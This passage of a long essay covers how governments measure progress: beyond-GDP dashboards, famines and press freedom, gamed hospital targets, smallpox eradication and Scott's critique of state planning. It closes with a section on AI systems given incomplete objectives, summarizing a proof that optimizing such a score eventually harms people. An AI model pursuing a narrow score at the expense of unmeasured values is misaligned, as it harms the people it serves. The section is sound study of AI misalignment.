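
In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended paying more attention to people's well-being and less to production. It also wanted separate measures of how well people live now and whether they can keep living that well. A driver needs to know both the car's speed and how much petrol is left, and a single number that added the two together would be useless.

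Many countries now publish dashboards, which are sets of indicators with no combined total. Britain's Office for National Statistics has 59 measures of national well-being and updates seven of them every quarter (*Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, 2026). In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a worldwide dashboard of 31 indicators in *Counting What Counts*. Close to half of them are already part of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The proposed indicators include healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care, loneliness, fine particles in city air and the share of wealth owned by the richest 1%.

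A dashboard of indicators affects policy only if someone uses it to make decisions. New Zealand tried to ensure this with its 2019 Wellbeing Budget, which required ministries bidding for money to explain how their projects would improve people's lives in areas such as health, safety and social connections. The budget gave NZ$1.9 billion to mental health. The effect of the new procedure is hard to judge, because ministries could describe projects they already wanted in the new terms, and a government that wanted to spend more on mental health could have done so without it. The government that took office in 2023 dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label.

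Since 2021, British Treasury guidance has suggested valuing a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 for each year it lasts. A £1 million programme that raised the satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for a year would therefore produce benefits worth £1.3 million, more than its cost. The guidance makes the trade-off between money and well-being explicit, so critics can dispute the £13,000, but the calculation also depends on surveys detecting small changes in how people feel.

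### How closely GDP tracks welfare

A strong defence of GDP is that most of what it omits tends to be better in richer countries. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) tested this by combining consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. They asked what fraction of American consumption would make life in the United States as attractive as life in another country to someone who did not know what position in society they would have.

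According to teaching notes from American University, the welfare measure and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98 across countries, but the median gap between them was about 35% in a sample of 13 countries. Western Europe does better than its GDP suggests, while many developing countries do worse. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* reports that average consumption in France was only 60% of the American level, but welfare was about 92%. Lower inequality, longer lives and more leisure contributed about equally to the difference.

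The high correlation and the large gaps are compatible because incomes differ so much between countries. If one country is fifty times richer than another, an error of a third hardly affects which of them looks better off. GDP is therefore good for showing that people live better in Norway than in Niger, but few governments choose between options that far apart. An extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years raises GDP by about 10%, and a country could easily lose that much welfare through longer working hours or worse health without noticeably changing the correlation across countries.

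Consumption is also a large part of the welfare measure, so some of the correlation is built in. The measure has no separate term for pollution or depletion, and some of that damage would reduce welfare only years later. In an example from the UN High-Level Expert Group, GDP per person in Eastern Africa rose steadily while an index of biodiversity kept falling. Rising GDP therefore doesn't guarantee that biodiversity will be preserved, though the two trends don't show that growth caused the loss.

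### One number or many

GDP weights goods and services by their market prices. A dollar counts the same whoever spends it, and anything without a price usually counts for nothing. Because the market sets these weights, nobody has to defend them, and GDP can seem more objective than an index whose designers chose the weights themselves.

A dashboard avoids choosing weights, but it often cannot show whether a country is better off overall. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for income and 0.6 for health, while country B scores 0.7 and 0.75. With equal weights, A leads by 0.75 to 0.725. If health gets 60% of the weight, B leads by 0.73 to 0.72. A dashboard would show the four scores and leave readers to weigh them. This is honest, but it lets a government emphasize whichever indicators have improved, as American officers in Vietnam could do with their many measures of progress.

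Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who created the Human Development Index, believed that only another single number could compete with GDP for attention. Sen, who helped design the index, at first thought a single number too crude but later accepted the idea. Critics have proposed several hundred alternatives to GDP, and *Building consensus on societal wellbeing* (2025) argues that their failure to agree on one has helped GDP keep its position. *WISE Accounts* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that most alternatives have nothing like the detailed accounts economists use to trace why GDP has changed. GDP also appears every quarter, while several indicators on the UN dashboard are two to four years out of date.

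The UN High-Level Expert Group wanted headline numbers to accompany its dashboard but could not agree on any. One option it considered was to take household income per person and raise or lower it according to how equal the country's incomes are. Another would also reduce that figure where health or the environment fell short of a benchmark. This second option requires estimates of how much income people would give up for benefits such as cleaner air. Researchers have reasonable estimates for life expectancy but not yet for many other things.

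Governments are also divided, with some wanting no headline number, others a few, and others a single index (United Nations, 2026). Spain and Malaysia are leading talks, which resumed in November 2026, towards a General Assembly resolution. The proposals would keep GDP and publish the new measures alongside it, so they would not by themselves stop a government from rewarding its officials for growth alone.

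## Whether narrow goals or silenced feedback caused the disasters

China's rivers became cleaner near monitoring stations after the central government gave local officials a target for water pollution. One explanation for the earlier pollution is that the officials' previous target, economic growth, left out clean water, so they needed a more complete goal. Another is that people living beside dirty rivers could not vote the officials out, so the harm continued until Beijing chose to act. People disagree in the same way about most of the other cases.

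According to the narrow-goal explanation, an incomplete objective is enough to cause ruin if people pursue it hard. An official who counts only cotton will give up any amount of water for slightly more cotton. The official need not be cruel, ignorant or part of a dictatorship. A skilled official does more harm, because they find more ways to use up whatever the plan doesn't count. Complaints about the water achieve nothing, because water has no weight in the decision.

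Defenders of the feedback explanation reply that narrow goals are common and rarely lead to disaster. Tax offices aim to raise revenue, and railways aim to run on time. When they do harm, people complain, sue, strike, vote or leave, and managers have to respond. On this view, disaster follows when the people harmed cannot do any of this. Every goal leaves something out, so people must be free to point out what is missing, and those in charge must have a reason to listen.

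### Scott's four conditions

Scott combines parts of both explanations. He attributes the worst disasters of state planning to four conditions and writes that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster." The first is administrative ordering, meaning the records and simplifications that make a society legible and a huge scheme possible. The second is a high-modernist ideology, which makes leaders want such a scheme. The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry it out. The fourth is a prostrate civil society, one whose unions, churches, newspapers and other associations are too weak to resist. War, revolution and economic collapse often produce the last two conditions together.

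These conditions explain how a bad plan goes ahead on a large scale. In Scott's view, the plan is bad because it ignores metis.

Scott does not define "full-fledged", so a defender could dismiss any counterexample as too small. The number of deaths is a clearer standard, and the claim does fairly well by it. None of the failures in Canada or American cities killed nearly as many people as the Soviet and Chinese famines. But two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under a British government that had no plan to remake society. Scott's claim covers only social engineering, so Bengal does not refute it, but it suggests that unaccountable rule can cause mass death without such a plan.

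### Sen on famine and the press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that silenced feedback causes disasters. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, gives two reasons why elections and a free press help prevent famine. Rulers do not starve, so a famine does them little harm unless they face elections and an opposition. Newspapers also provide early warning and report facts that an unelected government would rather censor. China had neither safeguard during the Great Leap Forward. As the famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. In 1962 Mao told 7,000 officials that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below". Sen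 points out that Mao was interested only in better information and ignored the pressure that elections put on rulers.

India had severe crop failures after independence in 1947 but, in Sen's view, no substantial famine. Sen also compares four African countries. Between 1979–81 and 1983–84, food production fell by 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe, but neither had a famine. It fell by only 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, and both had famines. Sudan and Ethiopia were also fighting civil wars, which complicates the comparison. And Zimbabwe's government, though elected, stopped food deliveries in 1984 to drought-stricken parts of Matabeleland, where the opposition was strong.

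India's record on ordinary hunger and disease was much worse than its record on famine. In the early 1980s its death rate was about 12 per thousand, compared with about 7 in China. In a population of some 680 million, that difference meant 3.4 million extra deaths a year. Over nine years, those deaths would exceed the toll of a famine that killed 30 million. Sen accepts that democracies are best at preventing disasters that are easy to understand and arouse immediate sympathy.

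### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

India and China differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They looked at how relief changed over time in each state and accounted for changes that affected the whole country. State governments ran much of the relief, and newspaper circulation varied widely.

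When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more food through the public system, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. States with higher circulation also spent more on relief after floods damaged crops. A state's average income made no detectable difference. States with higher turnout and closer competition between parties tended to respond more strongly. States also distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them, whether or not people needed more.

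Only newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, not those in English or Hindi. This fits the feedback explanation, because regional papers cover local crises and reach more of the people who depend on state relief. It also makes general social progress a less likely explanation, though literacy in the regional language could still have increased both newspaper sales and pressure on politicians. Besley and Burgess tried to address such problems by using differences in newspaper ownership to predict circulation, and the result held.

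However, the amount of extra food was small compared with the lost crops, and the study measured relief, not deaths. It is good evidence that newspapers made state governments more responsive, but it does not show that newspapers prevented famines.

### Famines in democracies

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that India did have a famine after independence, in the state of Bihar in 1966–67. Registered deaths there were 34% higher in 1967 than in 1968, and officials declared a famine. Southern Sudan had a severe famine in the late 1980s, when the country had competitive elections and a free press. Southerners had too few seats in the national assembly, and the newspapers largely ignored them. In Nigeria, newspapers helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north in 1973–74, although the country had a military government.

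Malawi's famine of 2002 is a different kind of exception. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that the country had a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames the government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on, which suggests that feedback does little good when the people who receive it lack the means to act.

Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Except for the one in southern Sudan, every famine in a country scoring 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people. Freer countries are often richer and more peaceful, so free expression may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern supports a weaker version of Sen's claim, that famines in open societies are rarer and usually smaller.

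Poverty also complicates the comparison between India and China. *The Ripple that Drowns* (Ó Gráda, 2007) cites estimates that put Chinese income per person in 1950 at about two-thirds of India's in 1942. Among Chinese provinces, death rates rose most where people were poorest and harvests fell furthest, and these two factors accounted for 44% of the variation. Meng and colleagues found higher death rates in provinces with more productive farming, but a province can have both good grain land and low incomes. Ó Gráda thinks China's poverty made it vulnerable, but still holds the regime responsible for many millions of deaths.

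### Growth figures and night-time lights

Feedback can fail because reports are false, and satellite data offer a way to check them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported growth with changes in night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Night-time light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake.

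For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, a country that grew by 2% would report 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, its economy would appear about 15% larger than it was.

Light might track output differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez allowed for many of these and still found the gap. In an earlier draft by Martinez, the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. These findings make deliberate overstatement the most likely explanation.

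Public scrutiny may help even within an autocracy. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses a similar method for Chinese cities and reports less overstatement where more articles with specific economic data appeared on social media. It reports no such link for articles without data. Neither study measures the harm from false figures, but both suggest that officials exaggerate less when other people can check the figures.

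### Comparing the cases

The table compares what officials knew, what the people harmed could do, and when the plan changed. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Did those in charge know of the loss? | Could the people harmed object? | Did the plan change, and how soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German spruce forests | Villagers' losses, yes; foresters warned of soil damage by the 1880s | Villagers had little say | Slowly, over about a century |
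| US urban renewal | Partly | Yes, but they had little influence | New funding ended after 25 years |
| Soviet grain collection | Yes, during the famine | No | Quotas became more predictable after the famine; collective farms lasted about 60 years |
| Ethiopian resettlement | Yes; the relief commission had warned them | No | Partly, after several years |
| Soviet output targets | Yes, by the 1950s | Yes, but buyers had few alternatives | Reform in 1965 had little effect |
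| Great Leap grain purchases | They had a warning in July 1959 but rejected it | No | About a year after the warning |
| Sparrow campaign | Biologists had warned them | Scientists could, within limits | Four months after a critical report |
| Bali's planting schedules | District offices reported trouble early | With little effect | After more than ten years |
| Operation Speedy Express | Advisers reported civilian deaths in 1969 | No | Not before the operation ended |
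| Aral Sea | Yes, in advance | Hardly, under Soviet rule | A dam revived the northern part after 2005; the south has not recovered |
| Northern cod | Disputed until 1989, then yes | Yes | Fishery closed three years later |

In most of these cases someone in authority had good evidence of the harm long before the plan changed, so better information alone would have helped less than one might expect. Open societies did not always act faster. Mao called off the sparrow campaign within months of a critical report, while American urban renewal continued for decades. But famine kills quickly, so a one-year delay in China led to far more deaths than many years of demolition in American cities. The people who starved in the Soviet Union and China could not vote, publish complaints or, in many cases, leave.

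### Cod and urban renewal

Canada had elections, a free press and inshore fishers who said publicly that the cod were in trouble, and it still lost the fishery. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that free criticism is enough to prevent ruin, even if ministers did not heed the fishers. If feedback counted only when officials obeyed it, no case could ever prove the feedback explanation wrong, so a fair test has to be based on the rights people had beforehand.

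Ministers did respond to public pressure in 1989, but much of it came from people who would lose their jobs if the quota fell. People who would want to fish for cod ten years later put less pressure on them. Elections make politicians attend to harm that voters already feel, which helps prevent hunger but does much less to prevent the slow loss of a fish stock. The cod case also fits the narrow-goal explanation poorly. Canada had chosen a cautious rule to let the stock rebuild, and measurement errors undermined it before ministers knowingly put jobs first.

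Residents of Boston's West End could vote and protest too, but they were a tiny minority in the city. Sen recognizes this weakness in democracies and gives the example of Kashmir, where abuses by the police and army had little effect on how other Indians voted. Famine victims are usually a minority as well, rarely more than a tenth of the population. But starvation easily outrages people who are in no danger themselves, and they do not so easily grieve over someone else's lost neighbourhood. Public anger eventually changed urban renewal, but too late to save the West End.

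### Failures that governments reversed

The damage in Bali stopped while the government's goal stayed the same, which suggests that a narrow goal is not enough to cause ruin. Indonesia's government still wanted more rice when officials began to work with the temple schedules again, and Mao still wanted more grain when he spared the sparrows. Both governments had been wrong about how to get what they wanted, so even an official who cared only about the harvest had a reason to correct the mistake.

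That reason is missing when the harm falls only on something outside the goal. A Prussian forester could sell just as much timber after villagers lost their grazing, and Soviet planners could grow cotton without the Aral Sea. Such damage usually stops only when somebody adds the missing value to the goal. Kazakhstan built its dam to restore the northern part of the Aral Sea, and Chinese officials cleaned up rivers once they had a target for doing so.

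These cases fit both explanations, because public pressure is one way to add a missing value to a goal. They count against the claim that a narrow goal always leads to disaster, and suggest that criticism achieves little unless it changes the goal or officials' beliefs about how to reach it.

### Rulers who knew and did not care

Some rulers may have understood the harm and been indifferent to it. Stalin dismissed Sholokhov's reports of hunger. Ó Gráda notes that China's leaders kept exporting grain and ruled out foreign aid by denying that there was a famine.

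A plan may give no weight to peasants' lives because the government overlooked them or because it didn't care about them. A government that has overlooked a loss may change course when somebody points it out, but an indifferent one will change only if the loss begins to threaten its power or its plans. More accurate reports would therefore help in the first case and do little in the second. Hostility is worse still, because a ruler who wants to hurt a group may treat its suffering as a success. The pattern of Ukrainian deaths suggests that hostility played some part in the Soviet famine.

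Mao does not fit neatly into any of these categories. He believed false harvest figures, but he was responsible for much of his own ignorance, because he had made honest reports dangerous by punishing the minister who challenged his policy. China's leaders were not completely indifferent, since they eventually imported food, but they did so only after millions had died.

### What so few cases can establish

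Eleven cases are too few to show how much of the damage came from narrow goals and how much from silenced feedback. The countries also differed in wealth, period and whether they were at war. Scott's four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, even if each is treated as simply present or absent, and most of those combinations do not appear among these cases. Authoritarian rule and a weak civil society nearly always appear together, so the cases cannot show their separate effects.

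A single case can refute an absolute claim. The cod case shows that elections and a free press do not always save a resource, and the sparrow campaign shows that a dictatorship can sometimes correct itself quickly. The best evidence for the more modest claim that openness usually limits the damage comes from the Indian states, where Besley and Burgess could compare many crop failures and floods under one national constitution.

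Scott's claim that all four conditions are necessary needs a different test, using ambitious schemes that had the first two conditions but not the last two. Scott drafted a chapter on one such scheme, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a vast regional development programme in the United States under an elected government. He cut the chapter because the book was already too long.

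## Measurement that worked, and how the famous failures were selected

Scott's book is about schemes that went wrong, and most of the cases described so far are also failures. But governments have also counted a few things, pursued them hard and done a great deal of good. Any explanation of why measurement destroys unmeasured values has to account for these successes too.

### Smallpox eradication

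When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing roughly two million people a year. Most national programmes aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. Coverage was a reasonable proxy for protection, but a high average could hide unvaccinated groups. In Abakaliki, in eastern Nigeria, a well-run campaign vaccinated most of the city, yet smallpox spread among members of a religious group who had refused the vaccine.

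When William Foege, an American doctor in the same region, had too little vaccine for everyone during an outbreak, his team worked out where infected people were likely to travel and vaccinated people there. According to the Lasker Foundation, which awards medical prizes, they ended the outbreak within two weeks after vaccinating only 7 or 8% of the population. Foege later compared this to pouring water on the burning house instead of its neighbours. The approach worked partly because smallpox spreads slowly. Lane, a doctor in the American programme, notes that six to eight weeks often passed between the first and last cases in one family compound, so a team that arrived early could still protect most of the family.

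Front-line medics at first thought the strategy ridiculous, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Nigeria and West Africa*, but Sierra Leone had no smallpox left nine months after adopting it. By September 1973 only Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had continuous transmission.

Smallpox persisted in India even though most people were immune, partly because health staff often suppressed reports of cases. To find unreported cases, more than 120,000 workers searched the country village by village, and later house by house, showing people a photograph of the rash, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history. The programme also offered a reward for reporting a case, which gave villagers a reason to report cases that officials might hide.

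After the first search, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90% of villages, but separate teams found that they had covered less than half. From then on, independent assessors revisited 5 to 20% of places, deliberately including remote and poor villages that a lazy searcher would skip. They asked households whether a searcher had visited and whether they knew the size of the reward. If workers had missed more than 15% of villages in an area, they had to search it again. Later, searchers also had to report measles and chickenpox, and special teams returned to areas that reported suspiciously few cases.

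An official could hide a smallpox outbreak for a few weeks, but could hardly fake eradication. The virus had no animal host, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so hidden cases would infect other people until somebody noticed. WHO waited at least two years after a country's last known case before independent commissions certified the country free of smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

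The strategy does not deserve all the credit. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports that in several East African countries, transmission stopped before vaccination campaigns had reached most areas and before effective containment programmes existed. Eradication also involved harm that its measure omitted. The historian Paul Greenough has documented cases in South Asia in which teams broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. But the whole campaign cost only about $23 million a year, and it ended one of the deadliest diseases in history.

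The programme also relied on metis. In Ethiopia and Somalia, local people who knew the land and its inhabitants made better searchers than educated outsiders, even if they could not read. Central planners decided what to look for and how to check the work, but left the search methods to local workers.

### England's four-hour emergency target

In the early 2000s the British government told English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It published a star rating for each hospital organization, and managers who missed important targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

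The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. However, hospitals supplied much of the data used to judge them, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2004–05 they reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

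Bevan and Hood also found evidence of gaming. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. To meet a related target for finding patients a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In the worst example, one hospital met a target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

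Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) later examined whether the four-hour target had saved lives, using records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no comparable data from before the target, and it applied to every English hospital, so they used the pattern of waiting times to estimate what would have happened without it.

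A graph of those times has a large spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph well away from the spike and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. The target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes among patients who left, or would otherwise have left, between three hours and six hours forty minutes. For patients who left before four hours only because of the target, the average reduction was 59 minutes.

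Comparing death rates before and after the four-hour mark would be misleading, because patients who need longer visits tend to be sicker. Suppose that, of 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour, 70 would have left then even without the target and 30 would have stayed longer. If the normal death rates are 2% for the first group and 4% for the second, the expected rate for all 100 is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4%, or 2.6%. If only 2.2% die, the target has prevented four deaths per thousand of these patients.

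With the real data, Gruber and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was 3.1%. They estimate that the target saved about 17,800 lives in 2012–13. (The Institute for Fiscal Studies gives about 15,000, based on an earlier version of the research.)

The target also distorted medical decisions. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, but the extra admissions led to no detectable increase in treatment, so many patients were probably admitted just to meet the target. These admissions still raised the government's payments to hospitals by about 5%. If the reduction in deaths lasted only one year, each extra year of life cost about $43,000, close to what the National Health Service normally considers worth paying.

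The estimate of lives saved depends on the target having sped up a fairly typical group of slow patients. If doctors had mainly hurried the healthier ones, deaths in the fourth hour would have looked too low. But the patients who were sped up were about as old as expected and had slightly worse medical histories, so the study may even understate the benefit. Deaths from strokes and breathing problems fell, while deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay in an emergency department should rarely affect, did not. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses whose waits were cut most, and the reduction did not depend on how many extra patients the hospital admitted.

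A 14% fall is still surprisingly large for an average saving of 21 minutes, and other studies support the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. A study of more than five million English patients, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission to hospital was delayed by six to eight hours. The Health Research Council of New Zealand links the country's six-hour target to hundreds fewer deaths. Open Forum reports that a four-hour target in Australia reduced crowding but that its effect on deaths was unclear.

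Accounts that hospitals gamed the target are compatible with accounts that it saved lives. Much of the evidence of gaming comes from the target's first years, while Gruber and colleagues studied a later period and estimated that hospitals had misrecorded less than 1% of waiting times. Even then, doctors were admitting some patients just to meet the target. The target apparently still saved lives because many patients had been waiting too long.

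### High-yield crops

From the 1960s, plant breeders in the Green Revolution produced varieties of wheat, rice and other crops that gave much more grain per hectare, especially with fertilizer and irrigation. Breeders released varieties of different crops at different times, and some countries could benefit sooner or more than others. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, used these differences to separate the effect of the new seeds from other changes in developing countries.

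"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that new crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per person in those countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and their population would have been 223 million larger. An earlier version of the paper found that adopting the new crops reduced birth rates as well as death rates, which may help explain why more food led to fewer people.

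If the Green Revolution had never happened, GDP per person might have been only half as high. According to a passage quoted in Blattman's *The most important economic event of the past century*, this figure is very uncertain, because somebody would probably have developed better crops eventually. The estimate for a ten-year delay is more credible.

These estimates do not subtract environmental damage, such as fertilizer running into rivers or pesticides killing useful insects. In north-west India, farmers pumped groundwater much faster than rain replaced it. Matthew Rodell and colleagues (2009) estimated from satellite measurements that the region lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. Part of the harvest therefore depended on using up a stock of water, as Soviet cotton did.

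Higher yields also protected some land. James Stevenson and colleagues (2013) estimated that without improved crop varieties, farmers would have farmed another 18 to 27 million hectares in 2004. Nobody has put all these gains and losses into one reliable total, but the gains in income and survival were so large that slowing the spread of the seeds would have been a poor way to protect the water. Indian states often supplied the electricity for the pumps cheaply or free, and charging for it would have been a better way.

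### What the successes had in common

In all three cases the proxy was close to the goal. A smallpox case is itself the harm the programme existed to prevent, waiting can kill an emergency patient, and a larger harvest can feed more people. Enemy deaths in Vietnam were much further from the United States' goal of a South Vietnamese government that could survive.

There was also slack, meaning room to improve what was measured without giving up much else. Making patients wait in English hospitals had done little for their care, so waiting times and deaths could fall together. Prussian foresters had less slack, because the same ground could not easily support both a dense spruce crop and the villagers' animals. Once an organization has used up its slack, further pressure to improve the measure is more likely to damage something it does not measure.

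Outside checks varied more, from excellent in the smallpox programme to weak in the hospitals. Farmers could judge a new seed by their own harvest and stop planting it, except where governments forced them to continue, as in Bali.

The smallpox campaign could stop when there were no cases left. The hospital target also had a limit, since a hospital gained nothing by cutting a visit from three hours to two. In 2010 the government lowered the share of patients who had to be seen within the target time from 98% to 95%, which gave doctors more freedom to keep someone longer. Soviet factories had fixed targets too, but planners tended to raise them after every success. Farmers had no such stopping point for yields, and some of the worst damage came from continuing to pump water as the wells ran low.

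These features plausibly explain the three successes, but cases chosen because they went well cannot prove that they do. Many failed schemes may have had the same features.

### Choosing cases by their results

Scott chose the main cases in *Seeing Like a State* because they had failed, as its subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, suggests. If states had attempted 1,000 ambitious schemes, a writer could fill a book with five disasters whether 20 or 600 of them had failed, so readers could not infer the failure rate from the book. The cases can still show how particular schemes failed, which is most of what Scott set out to do.

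Successful legibility is also easy to overlook, because few people write about a land register that settles disputes or a census that helps put schools in the right places. Scott acknowledges in his introduction that free and prosperous societies depend on state simplifications just as much as despots do. He objects to combining them with high modernism, unchecked power and a weak civil society. But readers who remember mainly the disasters may conclude that legibility itself usually fails.

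In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong asks why Scott began with German forestry rather than English farming, where systematic experiments had taught landowners which crop rotations and nutrients gave consistently good harvests. German forestry looks like an even weaker example now that long-term growth records have contradicted the claim of a general fall in German spruce yields.

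### Markets and places left off the map

DeLong's better-known complaint is that Scott doesn't acknowledge his debt to Hayek. He bases this partly on the book's references, since the index lists Hayek six times but Scott never refers to "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the essay closest to his argument. DeLong suspects that Scott feared being taken for a free-market conservative.

DeLong also disputes Scott's claim that his conclusions apply equally to markets, calling it "undemonstrated". Like Hayek's followers, DeLong expects competition to punish companies that ignore their workers' practical skills. One of Scott's examples of industrial farming is the hard, tasteless tomato, which DeLong says shoppers buy because it is cheap. Farrell (2007) replies in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* that Scott does give reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, some of them compelling, but should have developed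 them further. Scott's cases cannot settle this argument, because they are mostly failures by states and do not show whether companies do better or worse.

In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson also criticizes Scott's claim that global capitalism may now be the strongest force making places alike. He finds that oil and mining companies in Africa often have no interest in standardizing a country. They secure the small area they need and ignore the rest.

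In Angola, companies were pumping about a million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it offshore. Their foreign workers lived in a gated compound and travelled to and from the airport by helicopter. The government received about $5 billion a year, but the country ranked 161st out of 173 on the Human Development Index. Ferguson contrasts this with the copper towns of colonial Zambia, where mining companies exploited their workers but also built them houses, schools and hospitals. Angola's long civil war and corrupt government explain much of its poverty, so the oil companies' methods are only part of the explanation. Still, people can suffer because nobody with money or power bothers to count them, and a list of failures drawn from overplanned villages and cities leaves out that kind of harm.

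In *Beyond the State and Failed Schemes*, the anthropologist Tania Li raises a different objection to sorting schemes into successes and failures. She thinks it is more useful to ask what schemes do, whether they are run by states or by reformers, scientists and charities trying to improve people's lives. Tanzania's planned villages, for example, harmed farming but helped the government provide schools.

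### A broad sample of large projects

The best-known attempt to measure how often big plans fail is a database built by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner describe more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, including dams, railways, computer systems and Olympic Games. About 48% met their budgets, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

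A project can fail by these standards just by finishing a month late. Average cost overruns also varied widely by type of project, from 1% for solar power to 120% for nuclear power and 157% for the Olympics. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and builders can learn from each one. Standardization therefore seems to help here, although it did so much harm in Scott's cases. Peter Love, an engineering researcher, and others argue that Flyvbjerg exaggerates overruns by measuring them from early estimates, before designers have settled the details.

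These figures are good evidence that planners are too optimistic, but we can learn very little from them about unmeasured values. The "benefits" are those that planners forecast, such as the number of passengers on a railway. A dam that opened on time, within budget and with the expected output would count as a complete success even if it flooded villages whose residents received nothing. The Sydney Opera House would count as a failure on cost, at about fifteen times its original budget, although few Australians would now want to be without it.

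The studies of discretion in Nigeria and in foreign aid also covered many projects without picking out the failures, but they too judged projects mainly by completion or official ratings. To find out how often legibility destroys things people value, researchers would need to choose many schemes before knowing how they turned out, and ask the people affected what they stood to lose. Marc Fried's team asked West Enders how they felt about their neighbourhood before Boston demolished it, but that was only one neighbourhood.

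## What the cases imply for AI systems given incomplete objectives

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a version of the problem that foresters and Soviet planners had. They train a system partly by scoring what it does, and a score can cover only some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, pursuing such a score must eventually leave people worse off. A few of the historical cases come close to meeting those assumptions.

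### A model of an incomplete objective

In the model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. The person has to act through a robot whose objective includes only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot increases that objective as far as resources allow, and nothing makes it protect the other features.

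Suppose a robot divides an estate's ten units of land between timber, *t*, and all other goods, *o*. The true value is √*t* + √*o*, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before. The robot's objective includes only timber.

| Timber | Other goods | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first four units of extra timber make the owner better off, so early results give no reason to stop the robot. Each later unit makes the owner worse off, and the last one does so by 0.84, nearly twice the total gain from the first four.

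Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes to the world converge to a stable state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise its objective. This need not be a disaster, because some features are tolerable at their lowest level.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm, where pursuing a fixed objective that leaves something out eventually pushes value below any chosen level, however low. Under these conditions, this happens whichever features the designers included and whatever method the robot uses. First, the possible states of the world that are at least as good as the chosen level must form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level, which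 tends to be true when people care less about gaining more of a feature the more they already have. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

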